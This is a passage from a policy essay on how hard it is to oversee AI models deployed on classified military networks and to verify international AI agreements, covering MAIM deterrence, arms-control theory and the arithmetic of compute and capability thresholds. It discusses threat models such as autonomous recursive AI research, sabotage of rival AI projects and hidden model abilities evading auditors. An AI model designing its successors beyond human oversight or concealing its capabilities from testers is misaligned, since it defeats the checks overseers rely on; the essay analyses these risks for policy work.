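The Pentagon, by contrast, can see the prompts and answers but not everything that went into the model. Its lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, which suggests that the concern extends to other developers' models. Fully understanding a classified model requires knowing both how the developer made it and how the military uses it, and in Anthropic's case neither side knew both.

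OpenAI's agreement is meant to narrow that gap. The company says cleared engineers will help the government on site and cleared safety and alignment researchers will be "in the loop". It also says its cloud arrangement lets it verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines, which cover mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The contract amendment of 27 February confirms part of this by providing for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in a region or a field such as cyberspace.

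This is more access than Anthropic appears to have had, but it is hard to judge from outside. The government blacked out the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section before releasing the document. In its public account, OpenAI doesn't say how many staff are cleared, which records they can read or whether they could stop a use they objected to. A cleared researcher who saw something troubling also couldn't freely describe it to colleagues without clearance, let alone to the public.

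Embedded engineers are not independent inspectors either, since a large part of their job is to make the system work for the military. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, told Biddle that the companies' closeness to the Pentagon casts doubt on the contractual limits they say they have set. That may be too pessimistic about OpenAI's safety researchers, whose job differs from that of its engineers, but only OpenAI and the Pentagon can know how much those researchers see.

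OpenAI says its agreement doesn't cover intelligence agencies within the department, such as the National Security Agency, which would need a separate agreement.

Google seems to have less control. Its contract reportedly says that the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) calls the contract more permissive than OpenAI's. Hundreds of Google employees had urged their chief executive to refuse all classified work. According to the Miami Herald, they argued that secrecy could allow harmful uses to happen without their knowledge.

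Biddle notes that none of the released Google or xAI documents contains an oversight section like OpenAI's. This doesn't show that those companies have no oversight, because the released set includes a classified deployment contract only for OpenAI. The Intercept was still waiting for the others when the article appeared.

### Testers, Congress and the public

Government testers could in principle see more than anyone else, because they can question the model on the network where it runs. It is uncertain whether they do so thoroughly. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that the Pentagon has sharply cut back its department-wide testing of major weapons systems. It also questions whether the Pentagon has the data to monitor systems whose inner workings are proprietary. The contracts are meant to make up for this by having the companies forecast the risks of their own products.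 Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects that this is a conflict of interest. The companies know their models best, so their forecasts are useful, but they are a poor substitute for the government's own tests.

Congress can demand answers, but it seems to have made little use of that power. The Brennan Center says that information about whether military AI use follows the laws of war is often hidden from both Congress and the public. Axios reported in April that Congress was far from passing rules on military AI, although interest was growing. Some committee members can presumably get classified briefings, but what they learn depends on what officials choose to present and whether members know what to ask.

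The public has seen only what reporters and litigants could obtain. The Intercept's lawsuit produced more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. Such documents provide little certainty. In the argument over "minimal refusal rates", the government's own lawyer could not reliably say, for at least several hours, which version of a contract was the real one.

### The view from Fudan University

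Chinese scholars are also studying this problem. *Drawing the Line*, a June 2026 Fudan University analysis by Zhang Aoran, describes a "visibility gap" in the Pentagon's classified networks. Zhang argues that a language model is harder to oversee than a conventional weapon because it can enter a system through an API, a plug-in or one step in a longer process. It can influence the choice of targets even if the military never buys it as a weapon. Non-disclosure clauses may keep companies from explaining how the military has deployed a model or whether anyone has changed its safety filters. Outsiders must rely on official statements, anonymous remarks, fragments of congressional hearings and investigations after something goes wrong.

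Zhang extends the point to other countries, which have few ways to verify what a private company's model does once a contractor such as Palantir has built it into a classified network. Zhang also argues that by hiring several suppliers, the Pentagon weakens each one's ability to enforce its own limits. This fits what happened to Anthropic, and it means that a rival state can't rely on an American company's published principles to limit the American military.

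The analysis cites an American official's statement that Palantir's Maven system supported strikes on 13,000 targets in Iran over 38 days. It does not attribute the explosion at an Iranian school in Minab to AI, because the public evidence doesn't show that a model or Maven played a part. Outsiders can learn how many targets a system handled without learning what the model contributed to any one of them.

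Zhang's analysis is an academic's view, not the Chinese government's, and it draws on open sources, most of them American or Western. Chinese intelligence services presumably know more. The analysis also covers China in much less detail. Its information on the Chinese military's AI purchases relies on an American research group's study of 2,857 contract awards, and it has no comparable account of who oversees the models the Chinese military uses. Zhang's main remedies, better records and independent auditing within secure limits, would make the Pentagon more accountable to Americans. Beijing would learn something from them only if the United States chose to share the results.

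### What public documentation would tell a rival

If a foreign government knew which public model a classified version came from, the developer's documentation would give it a rough idea of how well the original model reasons, writes code and handles different languages. If the public could use the model, that government could also run its own tests. If the weights were open, it could have the same weights the Pentagon started with.

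It should also assume that the classified version will do things the public one declines. Training a model to refuse a request doesn't necessarily remove the ability to carry it out, and Claude Gov's looser policy expressly allowed offensive cyber operations. A low public score on hacking would offer little reassurance if the model scored low because it refused the tasks.

The documentation would overstate the classified system's capabilities if the network held an old version with poor tools, and understate them if the military had trained the model further or connected it to a large archive of intelligence. It also wouldn't show who was using the model, for what, or on how many chips.

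If an agreement limited a model's capabilities, the public version's test scores could not replace tests of the classified version. If it limited training compute, a published total for the public model would be incomplete, because it would leave out any training that a government or its contractors did afterward.

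## Why would mutual restraint depend on what rivals can see?

A state that holds back its own AI development is relying on its rival to do the same. Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), the deterrence regime described by Hendrycks and colleagues, it must also decide which of the rival's projects to threaten with sabotage. It needs some idea of what happens inside the rival's data centres to do either sensibly.

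Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections to let rivals see each other's AI activity, but their comparison with the Open Skies Treaty makes the task sound easier than it is. A trained analyst can recognise a missile launcher in an aerial photograph, but a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one answering routine questions.

"Superintelligence Strategy" treats intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors, as the most worrying activity. In its illustration, a developer makes 10,000 copies of one AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. This would be especially hard for a rival to see because the outside of the building might not change. The rival would need to know what the chips were computing, which the owner of a classified network wants to hide.

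### False alarms and missed projects

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold accepts much of this theory but doubts that either side can see well enough to apply it safely. Governments mostly watch chips, computing power and data centres, which are imperfect guides to progress. Better algorithms or more efficient learning from data can advance a laboratory's work without any new buildings. Arnold's example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model of January 2025 cost much less to develop than American frontier models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. R1 shows that analysts can badly misjudge what a given number of chips will produce, though it doesn't show that chips no longer matter.

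Progress could also come too fast for spies to report it and governments to respond. The work is scattered, and Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models. He thinks China may have the easier job of spying, because security at Western laboratories is lax and an authoritarian state can watch its own people more closely.

Arnold's last objection is that spying can itself cause a crisis. A spy who learns how close a laboratory is to a breakthrough is also well placed to steal it, and the laboratory's government can't tell whether the spy came to monitor or to steal. Suspicion would be worse on a classified network, since the same spy might also be after war plans.

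An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point compares superintelligence with the first Soviet atomic bomb. American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive samples from the explosion on paper filters. Even with that evidence, some senior American officials refused to believe that their country had lost its nuclear monopoly. The first superintelligent system is unlikely to leave evidence that is so easy to collect.

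Arnold describes two ways that poor observation could end badly. In the first, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. The United States orders sabotage, China retaliates, and the two countries are in a conflict over a project that never existed. In the second, American agencies fail to notice a powerful new model design, so the United States doesn't act and China reaches superintelligence first.

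It is hard to reduce either missed violations or false alarms without increasing the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 200 large secret computing sites and 10 of them host forbidden projects. A rival's intelligence service identifies nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in ten of the innocent sites. Even with such a good record, 19 of its 28 alarms would be false. The service could demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but then it would miss more of the real projects.

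Arnold fears that governments would tolerate false alarms, because missing a real project could mean permanent subordination to a rival. Each side would know that the other was reasoning this way. A government that expected its rival to attack on weak evidence would have a reason to strike first.

### Whether threats can win transparency

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, their reply to the critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely. But they argue that any race for superintelligence carries these dangers, and that states would spy on each other, misread the evidence and consider attacks even if nobody had ever proposed MAIM. They add that governments won't rush to build verification systems without a strong reason, and that the threat of sabotage gives them one. On this view, deterrence begins with espionage and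 sabotage, then gradually comes to rely partly on inspections.

Abandoning MAIM would not make any data centre easier to see into, but mistakes about what is inside do more harm when governments are expected to act on what they see. A stronger argument for MAIM is that the threat of attack would give a country with an innocent data centre good reason to prove its innocence. But the country would want to do so only if inspectors could look inside without learning too much, which is much easier to arrange for a data centre that runs a consumer chatbot than for one that serves an intelligence agency.

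David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, had already objected that the plan was circular. As MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) explains, a deterrent threat needs a red line that the threatening state can monitor. Under MAIM, much of that state's ability to monitor would come from inspections, which its rival would grant because of the threat. Abecassis thinks a state might avoid this circularity by threatening things that are easy to find, such as ordinary AI projects or assets unrelated to AI. But that would be close to blackmail, which he notes states have reason to resist.

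Abecassis also doubts that anyone could tell when a rival had crossed the line. AI already speeds up AI research, and its share of the work may grow gradually, so a country could approach full automation in steps too small to justify an attack. Even developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do or how much they will improve it after training, and a foreign government would have to judge this from a distance.

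Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. They also say that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested that threat. The example answers only part of the objection, because Abecassis is asking whether anyone would notice a recursion. If a cyberattack took down the power grid, everyone would know within minutes that something had happened, and the uncertainty would be about how the United States would respond.

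*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), from the policy research organisation RAND, criticises MAIM more broadly. Mazarr restates its main arguments in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The first is that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. The second is that intelligence on a rival's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. The third is that each side would watch the other with an intensity close to paranoia, which the researchers feared would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

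The complaint about targets may be too strong, since Hendrycks and colleagues rely mainly on cyberattacks and covert tampering and think physical strikes are probably unnecessary. The complaint about intelligence is harder to answer, because a cyberattack on the wrong data centre is still an attack, even if it is less serious than a missile strike.

Abecassis would move the red line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. A rival could then check the size of a cluster without knowing what it was running, which is useful when the work is secret. But the line would also cover harmless civilian and military projects, and Abecassis accepts that it would delay some of AI's benefits.

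### The least a rival needs and the most a state can show

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that, in general, these bargains fail because inspections that prove a state's honesty also show its rival other things, which the rival may use in a war. Two rivals could often save money by agreeing on the outcome that an arms race would produce. Their failure to do so is usually explained by each side's fear that the other will cheat, but Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete because a state can allow inspections to prove that it is complying.

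Any deal therefore has to meet two requirements. The checking state must have a good enough chance of catching a violation to make cheating unattractive. The inspected state must also be able to give that much access without handing its rival a military advantage worth more than the deal. If L is the least transparency that gives assurance and M is the most that security allows, a deal that relies on inspections can exist only when

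L ≤ M

The lower limit comes from the calculation a would-be cheat makes. If we leave out Coe and Vaynman's discount for future payoffs, their condition for honesty is

[p + d(1 − p)] × R ≥ p × G − c

Here p is the chance that one period of secret arming succeeds, and d is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. R is the largest reward the rival can offer for keeping the deal, which a cheating state loses if it is caught or once its new weapon appears. G is the gain from having the weapon, compared with being caught and punished, and c is the cost of trying. L is the smallest d that makes the statement true. L rises with G, so a weapon that could decide a war requires closer monitoring than one that would make little difference.

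A state limits what a rival's inspectors can see because inspections might reveal enough about the state's weaknesses that the rival would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement. The rival can't credibly promise to forget what its inspectors saw.

Suppose that a 60% chance of detection would deter cheating, and that the inspected state could safely allow enough access to give its rival an 80% chance. The two states could agree on any level of access in that range. Now suppose the inspected state moves an intelligence unit into the inspected building. Inspectors would learn more of the state's secrets at every level of access, so the most it could safely allow might give only a 40% chance of detection. A deal would then be impossible, even though neither state is more eager to cheat.

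Coe and Vaynman call secrets "colocated" when they are kept with whatever an agreement limits. Classified AI seems a severe case, because the secrets are on the chips that inspectors would want to check. The American rule that a cloud for secret data must have its own dedicated infrastructure helps a little, because inspectors could in principle visit a provider's commercial halls without entering the classified one. But inspecting the classified hall could still expose its secrets.

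### What happened in earlier negotiations

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not aircraft. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies could count the hulls. Limits on aircraft were harder to verify because a factory that made civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers. Inspectors could have checked the factories, but Britain feared that inspections in general would expose how few military supplies it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

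Before the 2003 Iraq war, the office that had hidden Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Inspectors trying to confirm that the programmes had ended would have learned how to reach him, while the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. Iraq obstructed the inspectors, and American officials took this as a sign of hidden weapons, but Iraq had none. A government that turned inspectors away from a classified AI cluster could easily be misunderstood in the same way.

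The same theory also explains how the United States and the Soviet Union came to sign the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at almost any Soviet missile site, then realised that it couldn't accept such inspections at its own. The negotiators later settled on narrower inspections, including a sensor at a missile factory that could recognise a banned missile leaving the site without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. Soviet leaders had also come to think that their military was resisting inspections more to hide incompetence than to protect its power. The safe maximum for transparency had risen partly because of a better sensor and partly because Soviet leaders had changed their minds. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), a summary of Vaynman's later book, says that uncertainty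 from domestic political change, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible.

The model is a simplification, so it can't be expected to yield values of L and M for a real data centre. In the main version, only one side arms and only the other monitors, though Coe and Vaynman say an extension in which both sides do both gives similar results. The model also assumes that the inspected state chooses between being open and closed, and that everyone knows how much an inspection would reveal. That last assumption failed badly in the case of Iraq, because American officials were largely unaware of what Saddam feared. The model also leaves out false alarms, which are central to Arnold's argument. Coe and Vaynman write that a modest rate of false alarms wouldn't change the results much, but that a higher rate makes a deal harder to sustain.

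Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have since placed AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, in the collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. They argue that AI's civilian and military uses look nearly identical and run through the whole economy, so verification would expose too much. By contrast, international inspectors could visit a nuclear power plant and learn little about a country's conventional forces.

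This conclusion depends on what inspectors would need to see. Vaynman and Volpe assume that checking a frontier model would mean disclosing algorithms, training data and plans for using it. Checking a ceiling on training compute might require much less disclosure. They also suggest that running military AI on isolated networks with distinct hardware could create signatures that outsiders can detect. American classified networks are already isolated, but the Pentagon expects a secret cloud to be an exact or close copy of the provider's commercial one, so the hardware would become distinct only if governments decided to make it so.

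### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Nikita Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. They needed inspections because seismologists couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also spy. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language, and they never reached a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that required intrusive checks.

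*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses the episode as a warning to anyone designing limits on AI. No seismologist had worked out that three inspections were too few or that seven were enough. Each number was a government's judgement of how much doubt it would accept. An opening demand in a negotiation isn't necessarily a true limit, and either government could have decided to tolerate more risk. Still, it may be roughly right to treat seven as the American minimum and three as the Soviet maximum, which would mean that the condition L ≤ M failed.

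Scientific uncertainty helped opponents of a nuclear test ban argue against it. A country could muffle a test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but how well it would hide a test depended on the geology, the construction and any other evidence the country left behind. Opponents could choose the assumptions most favourable to cheating and insist that any remaining possibility of it ruled out a treaty, while supporters could stress how difficult the method was and what would happen to a country that got caught.

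Daley expects the same fight over AI and uses a hypothetical agreement to illustrate it. The United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute and let the other monitor it. Neither would have to stop developing AI. The agreement would only provide warning, so it would be weaker than a ceiling, but it might be easier to accept.

To confirm that a training run stayed below a compute threshold, a monitor might ask how many chips a site had, how they were connected, how busy they were and what data was passing between them. The same cluster might serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and military programmes. A rival could learn from the answers how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks were and which sites supported national security.

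Daley argues that fear of spying sets off a feedback loop. A state that fears spying restricts the data it provides, which leaves the other side with more doubt. Officials who dislike the agreement use that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more access, which renews the fear of spying. Better AI speeds up the loop, because the tools that help a monitor find a forbidden run can also extract secrets from harmless-looking records. The inspected state must also worry about what future tools could find in data it has already handed over.

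So better monitoring technology could make an agreement harder to reach. This seems to conflict with Coe and Vaynman, who credit spy satellites with making some Cold War agreements possible, but satellites needed no permission from the states they observed. Daley is mostly concerned with records that the inspected state supplies, and that state can respond to a more capable analyst by supplying less.

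No government has yet run an AI agreement of this kind, so the loop is a prediction. The loop may not be inevitable, since negotiators of the 1987 missile treaty escaped a similar deadlock by asking for less access and designing a better sensor. Daley wants AI monitoring to be "filterable", so that inspectors learn whether a state complied and as little else as possible, and the state can check what they collected. No one knows whether that could work against a determined government. Daley also proposes joint technical tests before negotiating positions harden. The scientists who did this for nuclear testing took two decades, which is too long for AI.

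### The case against seeking any limit

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue against seeking mutual restraint. They claim that China wants restrictions because it is behind in frontier models and the hardware to run them, and that slowing everyone down would help it catch up. They also expect that American courts would enforce a treaty at home while the Chinese Communist Party ignored it, so the treaty would restrain only the United States.

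Dodge and Hochberg also object that AI can't be counted and capped like missiles. The same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign, and switching between them changes nothing an inspector could count. They say inspections and ceilings don't suit the things that matter, which are chips, model weights and engineers. A note in the article says Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument, using ideas from a conversation with one of the authors.

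The example of the brief and the phishing campaign is a good argument against a treaty that permits some uses of a model and forbids others. It is a weaker argument against a limit on training compute, since inspectors can at least count chips. Daley concedes a harder problem with such a limit, which is that better algorithms can produce a more capable model from the same compute. Even if both sides could verify how much compute was used, that amount might stop being a good measure of what they feared.

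Dodge and Hochberg would instead deny China advanced chips through export controls. But they say governments police these controls badly. Smugglers have allegedly disguised the destination of servers, and Chinese organisations have sought access to restricted chips through cloud services. Their own policy therefore depends on knowing where chips are and who uses them. It can tolerate more mistakes than a treaty, because denying a rival most of the chips is useful even if some get through.

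Whether a leader gains from restraint depends on how long its lead lasts. Daley accepts that a state expecting a durable and decisive advantage would have no reason to warn its rival. If the lead is likely to be short, warning is worth more to the leader, because it may soon be surprised itself. Vaynman and Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expect the major powers to reach important milestones too close together for anyone to exploit the gap. Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. If they are right, the followers have more reason to demand limits and the leader has more reason to refuse them. The threat of sabotage is meant to change the leader's mind, but it can do so only if the leader believes the sabotage would work.

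Several RAND researchers want to make the race safer without slowing it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry more resilient, so that rivals would have less to gain from a conflict and progress could continue. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so no single moment would justify a strike and neither side would need to detect such a moment.

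That would lower the need for exact knowledge, but Mazarr still wants the United States to learn as much as possible about Chinese AI programmes. He also suggests hiding and dispersing parts of the American AI system to protect them from attack. If both countries followed his advice, each would try to learn more about the other's AI programmes while hiding more of its own.

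## Could classified work push a model past an agreed threshold?

Two states could set a scaling threshold on training compute or on measured capability, and they could also limit how much AI research AI systems may do on their own. The limits they chose would determine what each state had to show the other.

To verify that a rival has kept to a ceiling on training compute, a state must account for the rival's chips and all the training behind the model, including training done by the commercial developer, but it doesn't have to query the model or read secret documents.

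A ceiling on capability makes that training history almost irrelevant. Testers instead need the version the military runs, with the tools it has there.

A limit on automated research would require inspectors to follow the research itself, including who proposes experiments and who decides what to try next. In November 2026 California's government recommended giving the state the power to cap such work. The announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), defines recursive self-improvement as an AI model designing its own successor "without human input". Read literally, this definition would exclude a project in which AI did nearly everything and one engineer approved the result.

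### The arithmetic of a 10^26 ceiling

Suppose two states agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10^26 operations. The inputs below are illustrative and don't describe any real cluster.

A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second does less than that in practice, because it spends time waiting for data and for other chips. If it performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, it completes about 3.1 × 10^21 in 90 days. The number of chips that would reach the ceiling in that time is

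10^26 ÷ (3.1 × 10^21) ≈ 32,000

Two rules of thumb give the cost of other work. Models process text in tokens, which are short pieces of words. Running a model takes about two operations per token for each active parameter, meaning each weight the model uses for that token. Training takes about six, because the software must also work out how to adjust each weight:

inference ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

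training ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

The table applies these rules to a model with 100 billion active parameters. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, software scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to good scores. Each token therefore takes about eight operations per parameter, two to generate it and six to train on it.

| Work over 90 days (illustrative) | Tokens | Operations | Share of ceiling | Chips needed |
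|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a large archive | 10 billion | 6 × 10^21 | 0.006% | 2 |
| A million users, 20,000 tokens a day each | 1.8 trillion | 3.6 × 10^23 | 0.36% | About 120 |
| Reinforcement learning, 100 million attempts of 100,000 tokens | 10 trillion | 8 × 10^24 | 8% | About 2,600 |
| A million agents running nonstop at 50 tokens a second | 390 trillion | 7.8 × 10^25 | 78% | About 25,000 |

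Fine-tuning and everyday questions use little compute by comparison. An agency could fine-tune a thousand separate versions of the model with 6 × 10^24 operations in total, but each version's training total would rise by only 6 × 10^21. The model would process 1.8 trillion tokens for the million users without adding anything to its training total.

Whether classified work could push a model past the threshold depends mostly on how close the developer had already come. If a company trained a model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations, the fine-tuning in the table would leave it comfortably below 10^26, but the reinforcement learning would take it to 1.03 × 10^26. A rule that covered only the company's initial training, or counted each organisation's operations separately, would miss this because neither the company nor the military would have passed the threshold alone.

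Inference can also contribute to training indirectly. A military could use a large model to produce millions of worked answers, then train a smaller one on them, which is called distillation. Training the smaller model might take little compute, even though it learned from a model that took much more. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) excludes distilled models from its estimates of algorithmic progress because this extra compute could distort the results. An agreement would also need to count the compute behind training data, or a state could move much of the work outside the limit.

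The chip counts for inference are probably too low. Chips that generate text often spend much of their time fetching weights from memory, so they do fewer useful operations than they would in training. At a tenth of the assumed speed, the million users would need about 1,200 chips, and a real cluster would need spare capacity for busy hours. Even if the owner switched those 1,200 chips to training at the full assumed speed, reaching 10^26 operations would take more than six years. A chip count alone could therefore largely reassure a state that is checking compliance.

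The cluster running a million agents would be much less reassuring. Its 25,000 chips could reach the ceiling in about 115 days if the owner stopped the agents and trained a model instead, unless special hardware prevented the switch. Even if the agents were only checking software for flaws, their cluster would be almost as useful for training a frontier model as one built for the purpose.

Automated research may need fewer chips than that. If human speed corresponds to 10 tokens a second, which is a guess, the 10,000 fast AI researchers in Hendrycks and colleagues' illustration would process 10 million tokens a second. For the model in the table, that takes 5,000 chips. The project would need more chips for experiments, but a rival that looked only for clusters of 32,000 chips could miss the ones running the researchers.

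Splitting the work across sites would make it even harder to detect. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that states will be able to train one model across many sites. Their example divides 100,000 chips among 20 data centres. They argue that a government determined to cheat could afford this even if it made the run 30% more expensive. By the same logic, seven sites with 5,000 chips each could pass the 10^26 ceiling in 90 days if the lost efficiency were small. The checking state would need to account for all of a country's chips, including those on classified networks, because a clean record at one site would prove little.

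### How quickly a fixed ceiling loosens

A ceiling of 10^26 training operations would permit much of what the leading companies already do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer discloses that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026). Anthropic staff have since clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum thread about what the disclosure means for treaties (backslashN, 2026).

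"Most" leaves room for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, replying in the same thread, thinks Anthropic's strongest models may well have used more. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, associates leading frontier models with roughly 10^27 operations. Sacks was arguing that the proposed threshold of 10^25 was far too low, and a high figure for frontier models helps that argument. Kaplan has direct knowledge, but only of Claude. Kaplan and Sacks could both be right if companies differ or if the largest models use several times more operations than the rest.

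Nesov had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations, then halved the estimated chip time after Kaplan's disclosure. If a careful outsider can be this far off about a model on public sale, a government would struggle to estimate the training compute of a secret model without the developer's records.

The unit is also inexact, because an operation can use 16-bit numbers or shorter 8-bit ones. Nesov notes that older chips do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, while Nvidia's new Rubin chips do it 4.4 times as fast. A treaty that limited "operations" without specifying the number format would leave room for a long argument about whether someone had broken it.

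Better algorithms weaken a fixed number over time. Ho and colleagues estimated how fast by placing 179 models and 38 sets of test questions on one scale. They then related each model's capability score, C, to its training compute, F:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is how much the score rises with more compute, and b represents the quality of the training methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same score falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). The estimates of 0.168 for k and 0.297 for Δb make this factor about six.

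| At sixfold progress a year | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations needed to match the best model the ceiling first allowed | 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Chips needed to train that model in 90 days | 32,000 | 5,400 | 900 |
| What 10^26 operations buy, measured by the starting methods | 10^26 | 6 × 10^26 | 3.6 × 10^27 |

After two years, the 1,200 chips that served a million users could train a model as capable as the best one the ceiling originally allowed. The everyday work would still be far below the limit, but the hardware used for it would no longer be reassuring. This assumes that the military can use the newest methods, which is more likely if companies publish them, sell them or fail to protect them.

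Sixfold a year is the central estimate in a range from no improvement to fiftyfold. Most of that uncertainty comes from k, which Ho and colleagues could measure in only three families of Meta's Llama models. They also assume, without the data to test it, that progress is equally fast for small and large training runs. Scher and Thiergart use an earlier estimate of threefold a year. At that rate, matching the original model would take about 3,600 chips after two years.

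An older measurement shows slower progress. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. That figure is a poor guide to today's rate because image recognition is much narrower than the work general-purpose models do. But it shows that a fixed compute limit would have allowed increasingly capable models well before today's chatbots.

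A fixed ceiling on training compute would still slow progress. Frontier scores on the scale used by Ho and colleagues have risen by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. They estimate that better methods alone would add about 0.3 units a year if training compute were held constant. On those central figures, a ceiling set at the frontier would cut the pace almost in half. One set well above the frontier would have no effect until developers reached it.

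The states could keep capability roughly constant by lowering the ceiling each year, following the first row of the table. Inspectors would then have to account for much smaller clusters, many of them doing ordinary work. Both governments would also have to agree on the rate of progress, and a government whose secret project had unusually good methods would have a strong incentive not to disclose them.

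How much this matters depends on what the states fear. Scher and Thiergart point out that better methods also help whoever has the most chips, so the largest projects may stay ahead even as everyone improves. If the states want to stop one country from gaining a decisive lead, inspectors might be able to concentrate on the largest clusters. That would be a mistake if the aim is to keep any model from learning to do something specific, such as disabling a power grid, because a small cluster would eventually be enough to train such a model.

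### Measuring the model instead

A test of capability avoids most of these problems. It catches gains from better algorithms and reinforcement learning, and the number of training sites doesn't matter. But it is hard to choose a measurement that works and that a state would let a rival make.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed such a threshold in November 2026 for companies to adopt voluntarily. It uses pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the initial stage of training, so lower is better. Perplexity is the same measure on a different scale. Developers would agree not to train models below a certain loss until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

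Using loss as the threshold measure has an advantage for classified systems that its supporters don't mention. If the military adapts a commercial model, testers could measure the original's loss at the company, before the model reaches a secret network, without learning anything about how the military uses it.

They would also learn nothing about what the military added. Kaplan stresses that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) adds that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. The scores come from Anthropic's own index, with different test settings for different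 models, so small gaps may mean little. But the gap between GPT-4o and o3 is large, and a government could pursue that kind of gain in secret while the original model still met the limit.

Companies could also cheat on loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite because it gives no probability to text containing that letter. Auditors would notice this trick, but to catch subtler ones they might have to read the training code and data and try to bring out abilities the developer had hidden. Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit as part of a larger set of limits. They also warn that developers would keep finding better algorithms while the limit was in place, then improve very quickly if somebody lifted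 or broke it.

Tests of the finished model come closer to measuring what a rival fears. Ho and colleagues combine many tests by assuming that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the test's difficulty. This allows comparisons between models that were never given the same test, but it reduces each model's capability to one number. Claude models scored higher on a coding test than that number predicted, and lower on a test involving images. A military model could stay below a limit on overall capability while being exceptionally good at hacking, so an agreement would need separate limits for the abilities that worry the two states most.

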